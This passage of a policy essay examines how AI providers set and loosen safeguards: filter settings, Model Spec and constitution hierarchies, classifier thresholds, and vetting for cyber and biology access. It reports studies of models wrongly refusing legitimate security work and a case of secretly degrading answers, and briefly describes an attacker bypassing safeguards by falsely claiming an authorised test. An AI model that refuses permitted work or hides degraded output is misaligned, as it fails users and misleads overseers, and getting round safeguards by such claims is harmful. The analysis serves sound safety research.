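| What stays on | Protections against severe harms | A filter for high-severity content, unless Microsoft approves its removal | Amazon's automated abuse detection |

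Microsoft's arrangement is closest to the sorting described above. Any customer could set a filter to low, medium or high, but customers had to apply through a form to turn it off or have it label content without blocking it. Amazon let customers control nearly everything in a guardrail, including lists of forbidden topics and words.

The levels aren't comparable across platforms, because "medium" refers to how severe the content is on Azure and how likely it is to be unsafe on the Gemini API. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might have a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. A developer can't use a probability scale to block only the most severe content. However, Google returns separate severity ratings to customers of its Agent Platform, who could build such a rule themselves.

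Fine-tuning needs more caution than any filter because it can weaken many trained refusals at once. Toh and Jain review research which found that even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards, so the provider has to test the finished model as well as screen the customer's data for harmful examples. In 2025, OpenAI tested customers' fine-tuned models across a set of safety categories and blocked deployment of models that failed too often.

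A provider can still let every developer fine-tune for tone or format if it keeps running its external classifiers on the tuned model. If the provider hosts that model, it can also withdraw it if it turns out to be unsafe. But a customer who wants to use fine-tuning to remove refusals in a dangerous field should go through vetting.

### How published rules divide authority

Developers can change much more through the system prompt than through filters, and the provider's published rules for model behaviour define how much authority the prompt's instructions have. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels of authority in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them, for instance according to a user's age. Below them are developer instructions, then user instructions,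 and finally guidelines. Developers and users need explicit instructions to override most defaults, but context alone can override a guideline.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026 around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported that most rules remain defaults that developers and users can change. OpenAI kept objectivity as a default. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains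 that users and developers can ask for a one-sided answer, but the model shouldn't give one merely because it guesses that they would like it.

One of the smaller changes affecting developers is new guidance on how the model should use context, such as its memories of earlier conversations. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), preferences that the model infers from context must never outrank explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a developer's system prompt bans swearing, the model shouldn't swear even if it remembers that the user likes it.

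The other change concerns side effects, such as an agent deleting files it was never asked to touch. Mowshowitz notes that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects moved from root level, where nobody could override it, to user level, where an explicit instruction can. He regrets the move, though he reports that, according to Anthropic's Opus model, it made no practical difference. His regret seems reasonable because, while a user may accept risks to their own files, an agent's side effects can also harm people outside the conversation, whose protection now depends on other root rules.

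Anthropic wrote *Claude's constitution* mainly for the model to read, whereas OpenAI wrote the Model Spec primarily for people, according to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The constitution relies more on judgment and character than on levels, but it also ranks the parties. Anthropic calls developers "operators" and asks the model to treat their instructions much as an employee would treat those of a fairly trusted employer.

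| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution (January 2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A developer may alter | Defaults at developer level and below | Defaults, within Anthropic's usage policy, and how much freedom users get, up to the developer's own |
| An end user may alter | User-level defaults and guidelines, unless the developer has decided otherwise | Whatever the developer leaves open, with somewhat less freedom than a developer by default |
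| Neither may alter | Root and system rules | Hard constraints, such as the bans on serious help with mass-casualty weapons and on child sexual abuse material |

The constitution also has protections that developers can't remove because they exist for the end user. A developer can restrict what the model helps with but can't turn it against the people using it. For example, the model must still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services when a life is at risk. OpenAI makes some comparable promises for its own consumer products, including easy access to safety-critical information. It encourages but doesn't require developers to follow them, reasoning that they may not make sense everywhere.

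One reason OpenAI gives for trusting developers is that those who impose overly restrictive rules will lose out in an open market. This holds for restrictions, since frustrated users can go to a competitor, but not for loosened safeguards that harm third parties, since competition may reward the developer who loosens them. Providers should therefore be more willing to let developers tighten a setting than loosen it. Under Anthropic's constitution, the model should likewise examine requests to unlock behaviour more closely than requests to be more careful.

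Some fixed rules protect the provider itself. One of the goals in the 2025 Model Spec was to protect OpenAI from legal and reputational harm. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with being open about the uncomfortable fact that its own interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users. A company may reasonably refuse to sell something that would embarrass it, but it should record that as the reason, because a regulator or a customer would weigh embarrassment differently from danger.

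Neither document fully determines how a model should handle every request. Anthropic may give its models supplementary guidelines on particular subjects, including medical advice and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions. The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models, so a specialised model may follow other rules. Both companies also acknowledge that their models don't always behave as the documents describe.

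### Four requests, sorted

Profanity in fiction belongs in the open group. Any harm falls on the reader who asked for it, and the developer can reverse the setting at once. OpenAI's 2025 rules didn't require explicit permission, since a request to talk like a realistic pirate was enough to override the guideline against swearing. The 2026 version drops most of the detailed style guidance and lets style follow people's preferences. The maker of a children's reading app can still forbid swearing, because its instructions take priority over the child's.

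Safety filters are more likely to block fiction when the characters threaten each other. Google uses video game dialogue as an example of where a developer might allow more content rated as dangerous. The same scene could pass on the Gemini API, where the filters are off by default, but be blocked on Azure, which blocks medium-severity violence by default.

Adult content for verified adults is harder to classify. When the material is fictional and all the characters are adults, the people who asked for it bear most of the harm. The main risk to anyone else is that a minor gets in, which the developer can control with an age check. But the provider can't tell from a prompt whether the check works, and a developer that wants more users has a reason to keep it weak. The provider should therefore do light vetting, inspecting the age check once and then spot-checking how it performs. No developer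 should be able to enable sexual material involving minors or sexual images of real people who haven't consented.

Platforms disagree most about whether developers may allow sexually explicit content. Any developer can turn off Google's filter for it, but Google reminds those who loosen its filters that its Prohibited Use Policy still applies, and the December 2024 version of that policy banned content made for pornography or sexual gratification. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy banned sexually explicit content outright. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, reviewed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, treated erotica as sensitive content suitable only in some contexts. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would allow erotica for adult users. Two months later, OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate rules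 for users aged 13 to 17, which work only if the company can tell which users are teenagers.

For clinicians, access to medication doses and checks on their accuracy are separate settings. Access can be open, because ordinary dosing information is already in package leaflets and reference books and blocking it prevents little harm. The larger danger is that the model gets the dose wrong, which the 2025 Model Spec listed as an example of an execution error. No misuse filter prevents that, but a pharmacist's review might. For advice that goes directly to consumers, Anthropic's 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review it first. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) says the company has since clarified its requirements for high-risk uses in health.

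The other setting is the protection against self-harm. A nurse may need to know how much of a drug is fatal, and a suicidal person could claim to be a nurse. A general-purpose chatbot can't tell them apart, but a hospital can, because its staff log in. The provider should therefore vet the hospital and rely on it to identify its clinicians.

Google's "dangerous" filter category combines self-harm with weapons and illegal goods, so a hospital that loosens the filter to discuss overdoses also loosens it for subjects the hospital has no need to discuss. Azure avoids this problem by giving self-harm its own category.

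Exploit code fails most of the tests because the victims are strangers, the damage can be severe, and the developer can't control the code after a user copies it. It belongs in the vetted group, except for the few uses that providers prohibit for everyone. OpenAI and Anthropic loosen cyber safeguards for vetted customers, but Google's guide for app developers lists cyberattacks among the harms whose protections no developer can modify.

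### Signs of a badly sorted setting

If a provider approves nearly everyone who applies to loosen a setting, the vetting may delay developers without any benefit, and the provider could let all developers change the setting. But it should check before doing so, because a high approval rate can also mean that dishonest developers don't bother to apply. It could look at how many applications it rejected for good reason and whether any approved customer later misused the access.

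A setting is too loose if outsiders discover the misuse before the provider does, or if someone can unlock it just by typing a claim. The hacker told two companies' models that he was carrying out an authorised test. The safeguards he faced were supposed to be fixed or to require vetting, but in effect anyone willing to lie could get past them.

If many developers turn off a whole filter to meet one narrow need, as a hospital might with Google's "dangerous" category, the filter probably covers types of content that the provider should separate. Google's error codes distinguish content stopped by a safety filter from prohibited content, so a developer can count how many blocks it could remove by changing a setting and how many it would have to raise with Google.

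Sometimes one layer permits what another refuses. In *The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that ChatGPT's answers ruled out ever allowing explicit content, despite Altman's statement about erotica for adults. One complaint doesn't show how the model handled actual requests, and a model's statements about its maker's future policy are unreliable. But the user still had no dependable way to find out the rule. A developer building a product for adults would have had the same problem, with more money at stake. Providers can catch such conflicts by sending the same test requests through every layer whenever they change a rule and comparing the results with the published policy.

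## Setting the default threshold and measuring wrongful refusals

A provider that loosens a safeguard for vetted customers still needs a default for everyone else. For a classifier, the default is a threshold, the risk score above which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold stops more attackers but also blocks more legitimate users, so the provider has to decide how many wrongful blocks it will accept to stop one more attack.

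### The decision rule

Let *p* be the probability that a request is malicious, *B* the benefit of helping a legitimate user, and *H* the cost of helping an attacker. Answering gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *H* with probability *p*. It does more good than harm on average if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*, which means the provider should answer when

*p* < *B*/(*B* + *H*).

If *H* is 99 times *B*, the provider should answer whenever *p* is below 1%. This applies the earlier inequality for sorting settings to a single request. *H* counts only harm that monitoring wouldn't stop and that the attacker couldn't cause with another model. *B* includes the damage a refusal does, such as allowing an intrusion to continue for another day.

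*B* and *H* vary by subject, so the threshold should too. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this was because misuse could be catastrophic, which means *H* was very high. But a high *H* can't justify every block. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Any school textbook answers that question, so answering it doesn't help an attacker.

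Switching to a weaker model hurts a legitimate user less than a refusal does. A provider that reroutes requests instead of refusing them should compare only how much more the stronger model would help a legitimate user with how much more it would help an attacker. Rerouting works best where the weaker model is almost as useful for honest work but much worse for attacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost. On a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

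### How classifier scores and vetting change *p*

The effect of new evidence on *p* is easiest to calculate with odds. Suppose one request in 200 is malicious, so the odds are 1 to 199. When a classifier flags a request, the odds rise by a factor equal to the share of malicious requests it flags divided by the share of legitimate requests it flags. If those shares are 95% and 10%, the factor is 9.5 and the odds become about 1 to 21. A request flagged by this fairly accurate classifier is still about 95% likely to be legitimate, because legitimate requests are much more common.

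Few published tests report refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening the genetic designs that AI agents produce, reports both for Anthropic models asked to assess toxin sequences and harmless ones. Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, a ratio of 2.2. Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%, a ratio of about 11.5. Opus 4.8 refused slightly fewer toxins, but its refusals were much better evidence that a sequence was dangerous. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't prove the model screened the sequence.

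Vetting works the same way. The factor is the share of malicious requests that come from vetted users divided by the share of legitimate requests that do, and good vetting makes it much smaller than one. Providers also use weaker evidence about the user. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" in the safeguards on Opus 5 and 5.5, and OpenAI acts when suspicious cyber activity in a customer's traffic passes set thresholds. A typed claim of good intent has a factor near one, since attackers can type it too. If attackers make the claim more often than honest users do, it should raise *p*.

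A classifier's raw score isn't the same as *p*. A score of 0.8 might correspond to an 80% chance of malice in training data full of attacks, but to a far smaller chance in ordinary traffic. The provider has to check how often requests with a given score are malicious, and it will have few confirmed cases to check against. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided this problem when comparing Anthropic's classifiers by setting most thresholds so that each classifier would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes comparisons fair and limits the burden on ordinary users. It would be incomplete as a rule for deployment, because it ignores *H* and would give a harmless model the same threshold as a dangerous one.

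Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless to be surer of stopping harmful ones, and it calls this band of requests a "safety margin". According to Anthropic, the margin was larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 again reports a wider margin, citing the model's increased cyber capabilities. The decision rule only partly supports this, because a more capable model raises *H* but also raises *B* if defenders benefit, and the threshold should become stricter only if *H* grows faster than *B*.

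Moving a threshold trades wrongful refusals against accepted unsafe requests. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences on six small open-weight models and found that choosing between safeguards can involve a similar tradeoff. On Google's Gemma 2, a defence called Self-Defend cut the share of unsafe requests the model accepted from 11% to zero, but it could make the model refuse more than half of a set of safe prompts containing alarming words. Self-Paraphrase, which rewords a prompt before the model answers, caused few refusals of safe prompts but let through 21% of the unsafe ones. The models are old, so these numbers only illustrate the tradeoff.

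A better classifier can reduce both errors. Cunningham and colleagues replaced a system that judged prompts and answers separately with one that reads each answer alongside its prompt. In the final version, a check of the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, covers all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a stronger classifier. Testers found serious weaknesses about a quarter as often as in the older design, and the share of production queries refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Before making a threshold stricter, a provider should therefore check whether a better classifier would give the same protection.

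### A worked example with invented numbers

The inputs in this example are invented. A provider receives 100,000 dual-use requests, of which 500 are malicious. Its classifier blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 10% of the legitimate ones, so it blocks 9,950 legitimate requests and lets 25 malicious ones through.

The provider then exempts vetted users, who send 60% of the legitimate requests and 5% of the malicious ones. The classifier would have blocked 5,970 of these legitimate requests and about 24 of the malicious ones. The exemption is worthwhile if 5,970*B* is greater than 23.75*H*, which means *H* must be below about 251 times *B*.

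| Policy | Legitimate requests blocked | Malicious requests answered | Worthwhile if *H* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier applies to everyone | 9,950 | 25 | |
| Vetted users exempt; they send 5% of malicious requests | 3,980 | About 49 | About 251 × *B* |
| Vetted users exempt; they send 20% of malicious requests | 3,980 | 120 | About 63 × *B* |

The result depends heavily on how many attackers get through vetting. If vetted users send 20% of the malicious requests, the limit falls to about 63. Providers know little about this share, and it may rise because an exemption gives attackers a reason to pass the vetting or steal an approved account.

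We can also calculate the best policy for each level of harm. With the first set of inputs, the odds that a flagged request is malicious are about 1 to 9 for unvetted users and 1 to 251 for vetted users. For unflagged requests, the odds are about 1 to 1,500 for unvetted users and 1 to 43,000 for vetted users. The second number in each ratio is the level of harm at which the provider should start blocking that kind of request.

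| *H* as a multiple of *B* | Best policy in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Below 9 | Answer everything |
| 9 to 251 | Block flagged requests, but exempt vetted users |
| 251 to 1,500 | Block flagged requests from everyone |
| 1,500 to 43,000 | Refuse unvetted users entirely and keep the classifier on for vetted users |
| Above 43,000 | Refuse everyone |

Vetting some users gives the provider a better reason to be strict with the rest, including power users who have no institution to vouch for them. Before the exemption, the odds that a flagged request was malicious were 1 to 21. Once most honest users have verified themselves, a larger share of the remaining flagged requests is malicious, and the odds rise to 1 to 9.

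The example assumes the classifier is equally accurate for everyone. Vetted professionals probably send more requests that look alarming, so the classifier would wrongly block more than 10% of theirs, and the exemption would help them more. But the 24 extra malicious requests might all come from one approved attacker and add up to a complete intrusion, which could do more damage than 24 unconnected answers. Monitoring can offset some of that risk. If it stops half the harm from exempt users, the limit of 251 doubles.

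### Evidence that safeguards refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct study of wrongful refusals in security work. It analysed 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems from professional attackers. It counted every refusal as wrongful because the students had permission to do this work. The three models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

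The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing offensive terms such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. They also refused prompts that stated authorisation, for example by mentioning the blue team (the defending side), more often than those that didn't (21.8% compared with 11.6%). They refused half of the prompts that contained both an offensive term and a statement of authorisation. The models most often refused requests for system hardening, which means making a system's settings more secure (43.8%), followed by malware analysis (34.3%). They refused no requests for log analysis.

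The exact rates are less reliable than the pattern. The researchers identified refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases such as "I can't help". Three of them also labelled 200 answers by hand. The search agreed with their majority label 80% of the time, but it counted 50% of the answers as refusals, while the researchers counted 35%. The true overall rate is therefore probably below 12.2%, but scaling that figure down would not give the true rate, because refusals made up a much higher share of the checked sample than of the whole dataset.

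Most of the comparisons are also correlational, and students may have mentioned their authorisation mainly when asking for something that sounded dangerous. To test this, Campbell and colleagues removed the authorisation wording from the prompts, and refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This suggests that the wording itself caused some of the refusals, although the rewriting could have changed other words too. In their example, a student wanted a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. The student had a legitimate purpose, but without other information about the student, there was some reason for suspicion.

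Offensive vocabulary explained only part of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues trained statistical models to predict which prompts would be refused, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that used only the presence of offensive terms or claims of authorisation scored 0.572, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827. Banning fewer keywords therefore probably would not have solved the problem.

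All three models date from 2024, but a newer test suggests that wrongful refusals have become more common in some kinds of security work. *CyberDualEval*, published in November 2026, splits each task into explaining a flaw, writing a proof of concept and writing an exploit. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring someone to a working attack. The benchmark counts explanations and the lower-rated proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky. Five of seven closed models refused every risky request but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

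OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best among those five. It refused five of the 430 requests for an explanation, but it refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that the experts considered lower risk. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of wrongful refusals and also refused about half of the explanation requests. Under the decision rule, refusals should become more common as *H* rises, but the older Opus 4.8 refused more of the lower-risk proofs of concept (93.0%) than of the higher-risk ones (75.8%).

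These rates depend on what the benchmark counts as safe or risky. Pairs of experts agreed on whether a proof of concept was safe or risky 82.4% of the time, so some labels are debatable. Anthropic would also dispute the assumption that finding a flaw is always safe, since it deliberately blocks Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find. Even so, a provider that refuses half of all requests to explain a flaw is stopping a lot of ordinary auditing.

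The two studies also measured refusals from different layers. Campbell and colleagues mostly recorded refusals that the models wrote themselves, whereas provider filters and fallbacks caused 99.5% of the closed models' refusals in *CyberDualEval*. Refusals caused by filters should be easier to fix, since classifiers are quicker to change than trained refusals.

Stated context was no more useful in the newer test. The researchers added short introductions to 50 tasks, saying the user was a student, a defender, a penetration tester or someone running a benchmark. Three of five models barely changed. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering 37.0% to 50.7% of safe requests, down from 53.4%. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, with its refusal rate falling from 54.5% to as low as 20.8%. An unverified introduction can therefore make one model less helpful to honest users and another more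 helpful to attackers.

### Published error rates for production classifiers

Providers rarely publish a classifier's true false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests it blocks. The figures they do publish measure different things.

The earliest measurement is from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), in which Anthropic's classifiers increased refusals by 0.38% on a sample of 5,000 conversations. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran their newer system on live traffic to Sonnet 4.5, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. The new design explains at most a small part of this apparent drop, which they present as a large improvement. Their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of production queries, and the 0.38% figure counts conversations rather than queries.

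Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a wrongful block. The Hacker News (2026) reported a test by an outside partner in which Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques. After retraining its cyber classifier in June, Anthropic acknowledged that the new version flagged more benign requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

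The later figures are only relative changes. In Anthropic's tests, its August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. Staff had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then answer more questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. For Fable 5.1 in September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. That could still leave a high rate, and according to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards remained more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

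| Published figure | What it counts | Measured across |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38%, 2025 | Additional refusals caused by classifiers | 5,000 sampled conversations |
| 0.05%, December 2025 | Queries flagged, rightly or wrongly | Live traffic to Sonnet 4.5 |
| Under 5%, June 2026 | Sessions with any safeguard trigger | Fable 5 sessions |
| About 85% fewer, August 2026 | Biology fallbacks | Anthropic's tests of its products |
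| About 60% fewer, September 2026 | Cyber interventions per session | Some users of Fable 5.1 |
| 28% to 62%, November 2026 | Safe requests refused | 587 *CyberDualEval* requests, five models |

A low flag rate across all traffic can hide a severe problem for specialists. Suppose that one query in 1,000 concerns advanced biology. If all the flags fall on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% means that the classifier blocks half of them. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions at launch, even though they blocked almost all biology queries.

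The false positive rate also depends on how the provider defines a false positive. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Malware reverse engineering, log analysis and incident response are all benign, so a block on work like Hugging Face's investigation would count as an error. Penetration testing is high-risk dual use, which the classifiers are meant to block on Fable 5. The system card defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". By that definition, a provider could refuse every authorised penetration tester and still report no false positives. Providers should therefore publish both the rate at which the classifier departs from their policy and the rate at which legitimate users are refused for any reason, including the policy.

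### What a provider should measure and publish

Users can complain about a refusal only if they know about it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its system card said that safeguards against some work on developing frontier AI models would be invisible. Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness by altering prompts or adjusting the model itself, instead of visibly falling back to a weaker model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff," and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

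Hidden degradation is worse for a legitimate developer than an open refusal. A developer who sees a refusal can use another model, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it or conclude that their own idea failed. Hidden degradation also distorts the provider's data, because users don't report blocks they can't see.

Even visible rerouting can mislead people who test models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, falling from 93.18% to 55.56% as its safeguards interfered with independent tests. Neither score alone shows customers what to expect, because the public can't use the model without its safeguards, and the score with them mixes the model's ability with the classifier's decisions.

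Both main providers now disclose most switches between models. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says that API logs show the responding model and that OpenAI's command-line tool displays a notice, which other products will also do later. People using a developer's product may still see nothing unless the developer passes the information on.

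Anthropic charges for some requests about biology, frontier AI development and distillation (using a model's answers to train another model) even when it blocks them before any output. Its help page says this is because its false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. Anthropic therefore evidently measures false positives by subject, but the page doesn't give the rates. If a company uses error rates to decide who pays for a blocked request, its customers have a good claim to see them.

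A provider should measure the following for each model and subject, and publish the results whenever it changes a threshold:

- **Both error rates at the same threshold.** It should report the share of legitimate expert requests blocked alongside the share of malicious requests stopped. Outside experts should label the test requests, and some should stay private so that nobody can train the classifier to pass.
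- **The accuracy of real blocks.** Reviewers should examine a random sample of blocked production requests and estimate how many were legitimate. They should also sample answered requests, or the provider will learn only about the attacks it caught.
- **Who gets blocked.** The provider should compare vetted and unvetted users and report how many organisations account for most of the blocks. Completion rates by access tier would show whether approval actually lets people finish their work.
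- **The layer responsible.** Separate counts for classifiers and trained refusals would tell developers whether an exemption could help them.
- **Rerouting.** The provider should publish how often another model answers, whether it tells the user, and how much worse the results are on legitimate tasks. It should count any hidden weakening of answers as a refusal.
- **When the block occurs.** In *CyberDualEval*, GPT-6 Astra almost always refused at once, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of 246,873 tokens (pieces of text) first. A late block wastes the user's time and may not stop an attacker: Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra left working proofs of concept or exploits behind in 12 tasks that counted as refused.
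- **What happens next.** The provider should track how many users retry, appeal or leave, how often an appeal succeeds, and how long a correction takes.

Publishing some of this information could help attackers find the subjects where the safeguards are weakest. The provider can reduce that risk by keeping the test requests and exact thresholds private, reporting rates only for broad subjects, and giving the details to an outside evaluator. A provider that withholds its rate of missed attacks can usually still publish its rate of wrongful refusals, which is less sensitive.

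## Verifying applicants and monitoring approved users

A provider can't directly observe how many attackers pass its vetting, so it has to judge applicants by the evidence they can produce and then monitor how they use their access.

The evidence can address four questions: who the applicant is, whether the institution is real, whether someone with authority has agreed to the work, and whether an outsider could take over the account. A good answer to one question is weak evidence about the others. For example, a criminal can hold a genuine passport, and an honest penetration tester can have a password stolen.

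| Question | Typical evidence | What the evidence can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is the applicant? | Government photo ID, live selfie | Intentions, or who will use the account later |
| Is the institution real? | Legal name, address, registration number | Whether it is a front, or whether all its staff are honest |
| Is the work authorised? | Statement of work, client reference, confirmation that owners approve each test | Whether the owner of the next target has agreed |
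| Is the account secure? | Hardware key, short-lived credentials | Whether the approved user lends or abuses the access |

### Anthropic's entry conditions

Under the October 2026 rules of its Cyber Verification Program, Anthropic asks for more evidence as the permitted work becomes more dangerous. Defense Access covers defensive work, Red Team Access covers authorised attacks, and Specialized Access covers attacks on critical systems such as power grids.

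Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. They need a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* excludes photocopies, mobile driving licences, student cards and employee badges. An organisation also supplies its legal name, address and business registration number, and one of its administrators applies on behalf of everyone.

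Defense applicants must also describe their security work. Attackers have fooled models by typing similar claims of good intent. Because applicants make their claims under a verified name and have accepted the programme's terms, lying is riskier for them, though not much harder.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants proof of a testing team's work, and the proof depends on the applicant:

- **An in-house red team**, whose members attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses, must show that the employer has a serious security programme. A current security certificate would do, as would a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least a year. The team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, public research or a redacted test report.
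- **An established testing firm** needs one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.
- **A smaller firm** without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services and two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months.

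Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

Most of this evidence shows competence and a track record, but not authorisation, which applies to one target at a time. A certified tester has the skills to break into a network whether or not its owner agrees, and a client reference from March doesn't show permission to test a target in November. Reading every contract would be slow and expose clients' secrets. A provider could instead ask testers to register the systems each contract covers, so that monitoring could detect work on any other system. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lists such registration among its entry conditions.

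The account security rules also get stricter by tier. For Defense Access, an organisation must attest that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. If a key replaced every seven days leaks at a random time, the thief can use it for three and a half days on average, compared with six months for a key replaced once a year. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant login, which prevents attackers from using a fake website to capture login details they can reuse, and Anthropic will stop accepting long-lived keys. The higher tiers already require phishing-resistant login, along with background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

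Anthropic can check some of these conditions itself. For example, its developer console keeps a workspace inactive until the key settings comply. But Anthropic relies on the organisation's word for other conditions, including the background checks.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It has no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each organisation in depth with the US government. A Red Team applicant who already qualifies for Defense Access gets it while waiting. Even two days would be too slow in an emergency like Hugging Face's, so security teams should apply in advance.

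### OpenAI's identity checks and hardware keys

OpenAI's trusted-access programme for security work, Daybreak, has a Blue tier for defensive work and a Red tier for authorised attacks. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and they must be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the checks include a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same outside company, Persona, for verification. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business check through Persona, followed by OpenAI's own checks of eligibility and suitability.

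Because identity checks happen only once and someone could steal an account later, OpenAI also requires individuals to register a physical security key that meets FIDO2, an industry standard for logging in without a password. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count, because the secret must stay on the key. During registration, the key sends signed information about its model, which OpenAI verifies. Existing individual members had until 1 October 2026 to comply.

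In April, OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) offered organisations the easier alternative of attesting that their own login system resists phishing. OpenAI now has tighter rules for organisations in the Red tier, which must enforce single sign-on, where staff use one company login for all their services. API access to its GPT-6 Cyber model normally works only from network addresses that the customer has registered, so a thief with a stolen key would also need a way into the customer's network.

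A hardware key makes it much harder for a stranger to log in from far away. It doesn't stop an approved user from lending the key to a friend, and malware on a computer that is already logged in may get around it. It also creates a risk for honest users, because OpenAI's support staff can't bypass the account protections. Someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

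### Bank customer checks as a model for biology

A money launderer's transfer can look like anyone else's, so regulations have long required banks to verify who their customers are and monitor transactions for suspicious patterns. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose adapting this approach to AI tools that design proteins and other biological sequences. They argue that nobody can reliably predict from a sequence whether it is dangerous. Keyword filters are easy to evade, and searches for similarity to known pathogens miss new designs, so providers should also consider whether they trust the user.

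The proposal has three layers. First, researchers apply through their university, company or laboratory, which confirms their identity and role and vouches for the project. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts. It might accept many institutions for a small protein model but only those with proven oversight for a model that can design whole genomes. Anyone on a government exclusion list, or convicted under biological weapons laws, is ineligible. An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble can lose access for all its staff.

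The provider then screens outputs against the researcher's declared work. Suppose two users generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. If one had declared an influenza vaccine project, a reviewer would confirm that the sequences fit it and let the work continue. If the other had declared a study of mitochondrial genomes, the mismatch would lead to a closer investigation.

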